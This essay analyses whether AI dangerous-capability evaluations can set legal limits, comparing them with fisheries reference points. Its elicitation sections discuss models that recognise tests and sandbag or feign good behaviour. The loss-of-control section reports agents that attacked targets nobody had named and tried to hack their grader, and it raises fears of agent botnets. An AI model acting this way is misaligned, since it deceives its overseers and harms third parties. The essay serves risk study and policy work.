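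Other tests isolate one part of an attack. A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is a way of using it to make the software do something it shouldn't. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 points on each for how far the model gets towards taking control. Partial credit is useful to a regulator because a model's score can rise well before it produces a complete exploit. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that pass-or-fail scoring hides this kind of progress.

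Scores on hacking tests have risen fast. GPT-5 scored 27% on one exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on it in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

These tests can also cause the harm they are meant to measure, whereas a research trawl kills some fish but can't deplete the stock. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, built from 898 real vulnerabilities, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A regulator that required hacking tests would also have to make rules for running them safely.

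### Tests of automated AI research

To test whether a model can do AI research, evaluators usually give it tasks from a laboratory's own work and compare its results with those of the staff. This method stopped being very informative for Mythos Preview, which did too well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests. The company fell back on performance trends and its employees' opinions of the model. Its *System Card* (2026) calls the trends "highly noisy and backward-looking" and the opinions "inherently subjective".

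Timing people with and without AI is also getting harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that many software developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on how long each task takes.

Anthropic does have a number for this danger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the line if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for at most five times the cost. AI also crosses it by doubling the pace of AI progress. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of

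3 × 3 = 9 times

Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of

9 × 9 = 81 times

The pace must be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that AI was a substantial cause of the doubling.

The conclusion about Mythos Preview depended heavily on that last condition. The model's gains were above the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed them to other factors and concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. The explanation may well be right. OpenAI's models also improved faster than the usual trend between GPT-4o and o3, mainly because they were trained to reason. But even with published data, biologists argued for years about whether fishing or natural deaths had destroyed the northern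 cod, and only Anthropic's staff know everything that changed between one Claude model and the next.

### How a score becomes a threshold

The three companies publish their capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's definition of the one for manipulation. The table gives a few words from each company's thresholds.

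| Company | Danger | Words from the threshold | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known biological or chemical weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | "double the rate of progress" | Whether AI caused the doubling |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks (Critical level) | "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems, and how well defended |
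| Google DeepMind | Manipulation | "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" | How large a change is substantial |

None of these thresholds is defined as a test score. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail on "what evaluations will determine whether risk thresholds have been passed". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI also left out the details of its evaluations and hadn't yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. By contrast, the parties to a harvest control rule agree on the formula before they know what the assessment will find.

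Anthropic relied partly on judgment when it assessed Mythos Preview's biology capabilities. The company found it "hard to be confident" whether the model could significantly help a novice make a known weapon, so it applied the stronger safeguards. To assess whether the model could help create new kinds of weapon with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19, it asked biology PhD graduates to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. All of their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible ones. Anthropic also consulted experts who had probed the model, and decided that it was below the threshold for new kinds of weapon. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer had authority over the final decision.

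The decision seems reasonable on that evidence, but another company could have read the results correctly and decided differently. Anthropic had to choose the experts, the scenarios and the number of flaws that made a plan unworkable.

Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has had Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and precautions before a model reaches a critical level (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). This looks more like a fisheries rule, because ICES also lowers the fishing rate at a trigger value some way above B_lim. But Google DeepMind's process still ends with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025), which are again judgements.

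When in doubt, OpenAI reverses the burden of proof. In late 2025 it began planning and evaluating as though every new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. This is close to Froese and Pauly's advice on doubtful stock estimates. The approach is sensible, but as models outgrow the tests, a developer will be able to rule out fewer dangerous capabilities, and eventually the threshold will no longer distinguish one model from the next.

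### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it wouldn't make the model generally available. In the company's tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. It could do this without human help. Anthropic therefore gave access only to organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The program, Project Glasswing, offered them up to $100 million in credits.

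None of Anthropic's capability thresholds required this, as a footnote in the system card notes. The thresholds in the company's policy don't cover cyberattacks. In the forum discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one participant takes the footnote as a sign that the policy failed. Another replies that Anthropic may have dealt with a specific danger separately. The reply is fair, since Anthropic was more cautious than its rules required. But a less careful company could have followed the same rules and released the model to everyone.

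Skeptics suspected exaggeration, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking benchmarks and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI checked the public evidence by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of them test the ability to exploit flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

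Some of the skeptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about equal to it. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. A legal limit would therefore have to specify which version of a model an evaluator tests, and when.

Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the organizations were also spending far more on the search. Fisheries scientists face the same problem, since a bigger catch may only mean more fishing. If spending had also risen by 262%, the organizations would have found no more vulnerabilities per dollar than before.

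Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. In that case the result is weak evidence of the model's ability, just as a small catch from a depleted fishing ground is weak evidence of how well the net works.

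The model may also let less skilled attackers find flaws. A source quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said the model needed less detailed instructions than earlier models. A benchmark run by experts with carefully written prompts could easily miss this difference.

The restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, along with Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Mythos 5 was better at hacking than earlier models, completing 36.7% of the attacks in a test called CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as resistant as those two models to malicious attempts to hijack it when it worked as an agent. The main change was in the safeguards, which for Fable 5 included sending some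 requests to a weaker model.

A fishery reopens when the stock has recovered, but here the measured danger had grown, and Anthropic relied on safeguards to contain it. A legal limit that worked this way would also need to measure how well the safeguards work, which capability evaluations don't do.

### What an evaluation can stop

Fisheries managers set a quota before the boats leave port. Evaluators need a model to test, so they can stop a release but can't say beforehand which training run will produce a model that exceeds a capability limit. A model can also be in use inside a company before its release. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its staff had been using an early version for six weeks. The company had held that version back for only a 24-hour review before making it widely available internally.

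To look further ahead, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale between tests. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions that far ahead, and that in one area it had relied on observation and rough guesses instead.

Evaluations can still interrupt training, as in the case of OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

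Further tests led OpenAI to class Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after it first raised the possibility. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the flaws in that test in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra used two previously unknown vulnerabilities while solving it. When experts tested Astra on a well-defended browser, it built an attack that could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened a web page file.

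OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August. This is the nearest thing so far to an evaluation limiting further scaling. However, the Hugging Face break-in happened shortly before, and OpenAI says the two-week pause resulted from it, so nobody can tell how much training the test results alone would have stopped.

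Reaching the highest level didn't stop Astra's release either. OpenAI decided that its safeguards were good enough to release the model, with tighter access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had meanwhile begun to rewrite the framework that defines the levels.

### Thresholds written by the companies they limit

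Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. ICES, by comparison, expects its reference points to last five to ten years at most. Some of Anthropic's changes were about governance, but two were about the thresholds.

The first came on 2 April, five days before the Mythos Preview announcement. Readers had noticed that the rule about doubling progress could refer to either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified the pace of progress, which is harder to double because twice as much research doesn't usually produce twice as much progress. The company says the change clarifies what it had always meant.

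The second concerned new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In April Anthropic acknowledged that under "a very literal reading" of its threshold, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave weapons developers significant help, just by making them more productive. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so on 26 May. A model now meets the threshold if it can substitute for one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity keeps such weapons out of reach.

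The new wording is probably better, since the old one could have covered almost any useful model. Fisheries scientists also revise their reference points, as Canada's did for northern cod, but those scientists didn't own the boats subject to the limits. When a company redefines a threshold that its own model has arguably crossed, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or making an excuse, even if it is sincere.

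Compliance raises the same difficulty. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses Anthropic of missing the deadline its own policy set for explaining the model's risks, and no regulator exists to rule on the charge. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports that the new policy requires, but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers need to make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

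### How closely the tests track harm

The main argument for evaluations is that they test capability directly, so an official doesn't have to infer it from compute or loss. A compute threshold would treat two models trained with the same number of operations alike, even if only one of them could hack into a bank's computer systems.

The argument is strong in cybersecurity. An attacker could use a working exploit for a real browser the same day, so the test result is already part of the harm. The amount of damage still depends on how quickly people fix the flaw and how many attackers get access to the model.

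Benchmark scores are a weaker guide to what models help people do in biology. Hong and colleagues chose AI models that scored well on biology benchmarks, including some on which the leading models beat human experts. Yet the models made no detectable difference to how many novices in their trial finished the work. A regulator who used the benchmarks would have judged the models dangerous, while one who used the trial might have allowed them. Both would have been using dangerous-capability evaluations, so a law would have to specify which kind it requires.

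Tests of automated research measure harm even less directly. A model that speeds up AI research hurts nobody directly, and the danger depends on what later models could do and whether people could still control them. These tests have much the same weakness as pretraining loss, because a regulator would need a theory of how faster research leads to harm before a result could justify a limit.

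## The gap between what a test shows and what a model can do

The result of a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on the evaluators' skill and budget as well as the model. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the program that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. With the new scaffold, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could keep trying. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites this case as evidence that tests can't establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

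The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or training. Because of this gap, a test result is only a lower bound on capability, and evaluators learn less from a failure than from a success. They know a model can write exploits once it has written a working one, but if it fails, it may be incapable, or they may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

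Even the lower bound can be too high. A model may cheat, so people at METR check suspicious runs before counting them. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. Evaluators can catch such errors by looking closely at what the model produced, but they can't use this method to find an ability that nobody has brought out.

### Elicitation as catchability

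Fisheries scientists have a similar problem, because a trawl catches only some of the fish. A test has a rough equivalent to their equation:

survey index = catchability × biomass

test result = elicitation × capability

Elicitation here is the share of the model's best possible performance that the evaluators reached. If GPT-4 Turbo's best possible score was 100%, elicitation was 0.05 in the original test and 0.71 in Project Naptime's single attempts.

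A survey can be useful even if nobody knows its catchability, as long as catchability stays the same. If the haul halves, the stock has fallen by about half. Scientists can also estimate catchability by comparing the fall in the survey index with the fleet's catch. If the fleet takes 20,000 tonnes and the index falls by 10%, the stock was about 200,000 tonnes, ignoring growth and natural deaths. AI evaluators have no routine way to make a similar estimate, since they can't remove a known amount of capability from a model and see how far its score falls.

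Elicitation can also change after the test. A survey from 2015 records the fish that were there in 2015, but people keep finding better ways to use an existing model. If a new tool raises elicitation from 0.5 to 0.8, users can get 60% more out of a model that hasn't changed. A test report therefore has to describe the method as well as the score. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim without that description is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

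For a legal limit, the regulator needs an upper bound on a model's capability, which requires a lower bound on how much of that capability the tests elicited. If evaluators are sure they elicited at least half, a score of 30% means that the model's true ability is at most 60%. If they can only be sure they elicited a twentieth, its true ability could be as high as 100%.

### How large the gap has been

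*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the earliest broad estimate of how much post-training methods improve models. It expresses each method's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

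Most of the methods had gains above 5, and fine-tuning (brief extra training for a particular purpose) typically took less than 1% as much compute as the original training. With a gain of 5, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26, the American reporting threshold.

That only holds for the benchmark used. Training a model to follow instructions raised its scores on tests of following instructions as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it didn't help on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues also took their figures from papers that introduced the methods, which probably tested them on tasks where they worked well. Developers have since built several of these methods into their models, including step-by-step reasoning, so evaluators now get some of those gains without extra work. The present gap comes from methods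 that people have yet to discover.

The gap can also be expressed as time. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents with the best setups would solve 90% of the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and that agents with a simple setup would do so in January 2028, nearly two years later. For the hacking benchmark Cybench, the two dates were only six months apart. They think this difference is smaller because far fewer people had worked on raising Cybench scores. If so, a small measured gap may only mean that little work has gone into raising scores, and a regulator would be wrong to find it reassuring.

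The UK's AI Security Institute has since measured one cause of the gap, the limit on how much text a model may process during a task (its token budget). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gains from larger budgets on five of those benchmarks.

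| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

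No single correction would fit all five benchmarks. HealthBench had by far the largest increase in budget but almost no gain. The other two tested hacking. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so nobody knows how well they would have done with more.

Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones were mostly still improving near the budget cap. A test with a fixed budget will therefore understate the abilities of new models more than those of old ones, making AI progress look slower than it is. The catch rate for northern cod was similarly misleading, since it held up while the stock shrank.

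These results have some weaknesses. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models. In half of the runs in the table, the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, and every run counted as a success if any of up to 999 answers was correct. That scoring is generous for an exam question, where the person asking doesn't know the answer, but fairer for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit worked. On the other hand, McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a determined user could probably get more out of the models than they did.

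### METR's difficulty in measuring research ability

Some abilities are hard to score even when evaluators have gotten a model to show them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

METR had already warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

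Such tasks extend the range of the tests but introduce new errors. A program can check whether code works, but a person has to read a proposed evaluation and judge whether it is useful. A bad result is also harder to interpret, because the models may lack research judgment or may not have known what METR's staff wanted, which a better prompt might have fixed.

The human times used for comparison are uncertain too. METR averages the times of the experts who succeed at each task. These experts know less about the project than someone who works on it every day, so METR thinks the times are probably too long. But leaving out the people who failed biases the times downward.

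In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The blogger also calculated that if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by about as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then really be about 7 or 37 hours. At one doubling every seven months, that is an error of about eight months of progress in either direction.

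But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data therefore seem a much better guide to how fast models are improving than to how good any one of them is. Trawl surveys, likewise, are better at tracking changes in a fish stock than at measuring its size. Forecasters mainly need the trend, but applying a legal limit to individual models requires knowing how capable each one is. ErnestScribbler adds that even the trend could be wrong if METR used stronger experts for harder tasks.

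A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which is reassuring for measurements of current models. But the finding for shorter tasks suggests that some of the earlier growth in horizons was easier than it looked.

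Even for horizons METR can measure, the estimates are too uncertain to support a legal limit. If a law prohibited horizons above 16 hours, an official couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 complied, because *i underestimated ai capabilities again* gives the model's horizon a 95% range of about 5 hours to more than 60.

### Models that recognize a test

All these estimates assume that the model is trying to do well. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might recognize a test for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, and deliberately do badly. The developer could then give it too little protection against misuse or theft. Barnett and Thiergart describe this as a possibility and don't estimate how often it happens.

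A model that held back only on tasks that looked dangerous would be a harder problem than poor prompting. Evaluators can correct for poor prompting by measuring how much a better scaffold or a bigger budget adds on harmless tasks and allowing for a similar gain on dangerous ones. If the model were holding back, that correction would be too small, and evaluators couldn't tell from the harmless tasks.

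A model that recognizes tests could also mislead evaluators about its behavior. Some researchers put models in situations where they could apparently cause harm undetected, to see whether they do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that bad behavior in such a test is informative, but good behavior may only mean that the model recognized the test.

### Ways to narrow the gap

One response is to leave a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers start protective measures at a level of capability below the one that seems dangerous. OpenAI's safety framework also acknowledges the gap, calling any one-time test result "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

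It is hard to choose the size of the margin. The gains that Davidson and colleagues collected range from about 5 to several thousand. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that models will pass through a harmless stage before becoming dangerous. A single improvement in scaffolding might produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability together, in which case a margin would give no warning.

Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and test a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's framework calls for a version that almost never refuses, and mentions fine-tuning as suitable when the company plans to release a model's weights (the parameters needed to run it). The reasoning is sensible, because someone who can only use a model through the company's service has fewer options than the evaluators. But a thief who takes the weights can do everything the evaluators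 could and has longer to do it.

Fine-tuning may also overcome deliberate underperformance. Barnett and Thiergart object that fine-tuning needs examples of success, and nobody can write examples of an attack that no human has thought of. This objection has probably weakened for hacking since 2024, because reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever works if a computer can check the result. It remains strong in biology, where checking one result may take weeks in a laboratory.

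Evaluators with access to the company itself can get evidence that no benchmark can supply. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal evidence to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reports the conclusion as a possible doubling of AI progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

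Publishing the redacted evidence wouldn't have settled the matter, though. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. Better access gives evaluators more evidence, but they would still lack an agreed way to turn it into a number.

The remaining option is to test models again after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that some failures may appear only in real use. Retesting would also show what models can do with new tools and prompting methods. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, so a regulator could repeat it every few months for the leading models. If a test found a dangerous capability, a company could restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but it couldn't take back weights that people had already downloaded.

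Retesting would also let AI regulators check old test results, as Edgar and colleagues checked old stock assessments, and this could matter more for a legal limit. Regulators could record each model's score before release, test the model again a year later with the best methods then available, and publish the difference. After a few dozen models, they would have a distribution of errors on which to base a margin. The distribution would still not account for any ability that both tests had failed to bring out.

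### Whether an evaluation can show safety

Taken strictly, Barnett and Thiergart's argument applies to any measurement. No survey proves that a fish stock is above its limit, and American fisheries guidelines accept a catch with an even chance of causing overfishing. A law on AI could also work with probabilities. It would depend on how much less likely a model is to be dangerous when it fails a good test.

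Barnett and Thiergart think that failing a test isn't strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. This is convincing for models close to the limit. In their example, a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt. But if a model fails even easy versions of the task, with good tools and a large budget, the gap between its test results and its real ability would have to be enormous for it to be dangerous. Evaluations can probably rule out danger from models like that. They are least useful for the most capable models, and a limit would encourage developers to build models just below it.

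The argument also depends on who would bring out the ability. To assess misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of a model than an attacker could, not find everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle. It seems realistic when the attackers are amateurs, but it may not be when the attacker is a government with its own specialists. Evaluators can't easily find out what those specialists can do, because that information is usually secret.

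If an AI system itself is the source of the danger, no such comparison is possible. The system might use its own abilities better than any evaluator has. It might also cause harm inside the company during training, before the evaluators have a finished model to test. Barnett and Thiergart's argument seems right here, and more thorough testing would do little to answer it.

Barnett and Thiergart guessed in 2024 that future models might need less help from scaffolds and specialized tools, which would narrow the gap. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which fits that guess. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from large token budgets, which would widen the gap. Perhaps the evaluator's skill is starting to matter less and the size of the token budget more. That would help regulators, because a law can specify a token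 budget much more easily than good prompting.

### Choosing a number

Suppose a legislature wants to prohibit any model that could succeed at more than half of a set of attacks. It has to set the limit at a test score below 50%, because the test will miss some of the model's ability. That score is 50% divided by the ratio of the model's actual success rate to its test score.

| Source of the estimate | Weaker and stronger results | Ratio | Test score at which the law must act |
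|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, forecasts for January 2026 | 55% and 66% | 1.2 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified, forecasts for January 2026 | 54% and 87% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified | 33% and 62% | 1.9 | 27% |
| GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2 | 5% and 100% | 20 | 2.5% |

The method is crude, since scores can't rise above 100%. Still, the ratios in the first three rows are no worse than many of the errors Edgar and colleagues found in stock assessments. A law could allow for errors of that size by setting the permitted score at about half the level it is meant to prevent. Allowing for the error in the last row would require a limit so low that it would prohibit models with almost no ability to carry out the attacks.

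That row probably exaggerates the risk for a well-run evaluation, because the 5% came from a standard benchmark rather than a serious effort to find the model's limits. A law could rule out such weak tests by specifying the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts. It could also require tests at several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, and prohibit treating a result as an upper bound if scores were still rising at the largest budget. Judging by the results on the 71 hacking tasks, none of the ten models would have passed that check.

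A regulator could probably set a defensible number this way for misuse of a model whose weights stay secure, if each result expired after some months and the developer then had to retest. The number would rest on far fewer cases than a fisheries margin does, and one new method could make it obsolete. The same procedure would also produce a number for a model that might act on its own against its developer's wishes, but there would be no good reason to treat that number as an upper bound.

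## Disagreement over where the danger lies

Whether AI has anything like a reference point depends partly on which danger a legislature wants to prevent. People in fisheries mostly agree that the danger is the collapse of a stock. Fishers want large catches, economists want profit and conservationists want enough fish left for seals and seabirds, so they argue about how big a cod stock should be, but they would all recognize a collapse and it would hurt them all. People who study AI disagree about what the equivalent of a collapse would be, and some think limits on models would do little to prevent it.

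### Five accounts of the danger

Much of the testing at AI companies concerns misuse, for example by terrorists who want a biological weapon or criminals who want to hack into a bank. But if every bank fixed the flaws that a model could exploit, the danger would fall while the model's test score stayed the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes capability thresholds because they mainly capture whether harm is possible and often leave out other factors, such as who the attackers are.

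Other people worry more about losing control of AI systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. A capability test measures only part of this danger, which also depends on what the agents try to do. A skilled agent that never attempts an attack may be safer than a less skilled one that keeps trying.

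Kaplan is most concerned about AI that improves itself without human oversight. Amodei shares this concern and writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. It is much less clear where this leads. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple extrapolation that reaches superintelligence within a year, but calls it naive. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, agrees that self-improvement is real and expects at least a year of rapid progress, but argues that it won't lead to a sudden takeoff. Even a perfect measurement of research speed wouldn't settle this dispute, because both sides accept that AI is speeding up research.

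Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold of doubling the pace of AI progress, and Cotra thinks it has already done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. But nobody has estimated where the danger begins, which ICES does for a fish stock when it sets B_lim.

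In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that limits on models are misdirected, because harm depends mainly on how people deploy AI and much less on the speed of research. One of their examples is a failure that limits on compute, loss or hacking ability would not have caught. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer during testing but was useless for predicting sepsis in advance.

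Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences, because organizations want proof that a system works before they rely on it. This is convincing for hospitals but less so for AI companies, which can start using their own models immediately. By May 2026 Claude had written 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, according to a company figure quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In a September 2026 note, Narayanan answers that many software companies have reached similar percentages and release products only moderately faster. That is some evidence against an explosion in output, though writing software for customers is different from finding better ways to train AI.

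Another danger is falling behind a rival state. Amodei thinks that a company that simply refused to build AI might leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and he wants to slow development without giving up the American lead. On this view the danger lies in the gap between countries, so a limit that only one country obeyed could make things worse. Countries that share a fish stock also compete, but none of them gains if the stock disappears, whereas a government might well think it would gain from being the only one with very powerful AI.

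The table matches each danger with the measures that would come closest to tracking it and with those that would miss it.

| Danger | Closest measures | Measures that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tests of attacks, with data on attackers and defenses | Pretraining loss, and compute where the model is small |
| Loss of control | Tests of what agents try to do and whether they can evade monitors | Compute, pretraining loss and tests of skill alone |
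| Automated AI research | Speed of research, AI's share of the work, human oversight | Any test that applies only before release |
| Deployment and institutions | Records of incidents, hours of use, market concentration | Compute, pretraining loss and dangerous-capability evaluations |
| A rival state's lead | Differences between countries in capability and total compute | Any limit on a single model |

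### Three hard cases

Some biological models are trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and they can be small. Suppose one has a billion parameters and trains on 200 billion tokens of DNA. Its training compute is

6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

or about an 80,000th of the American threshold. At Clark's price it would cost less than $1,000. It would also fall far below the special threshold of 10^23 that the 2023 executive order set for biological models. A cap on pretraining loss wouldn't apply, because that cap concerns the prediction of text and this model can't read any.

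A trial with novices might not reveal the danger either, because most novices couldn't operate such a model. But they could ask a general-purpose agent to operate it for them. Evaluators who tested the two systems separately might find that neither helped a novice much, even though the two together did.

According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. That figure doesn't measure how likely an attack is, but it suggests that checking only the largest models would miss many tools worth examining. Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, which works against terrorists whether or not they use AI. For small biological models, such restrictions seem better than limits based on any measure of training.

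Large groups of agents cause a different problem, because evaluators usually test one agent at a time. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a system, and somebody runs 500 copies. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

The real figure would probably be lower, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways, but copies that share what they learn could do better than 500 separate attempts. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents could take over much of the internet by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A limit on training compute would not restrict how many copies of a model could run. Aguirre's proposed cap on the speed of running a model would come closer to doing so, though a company could still run many separate systems,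 each below the cap.

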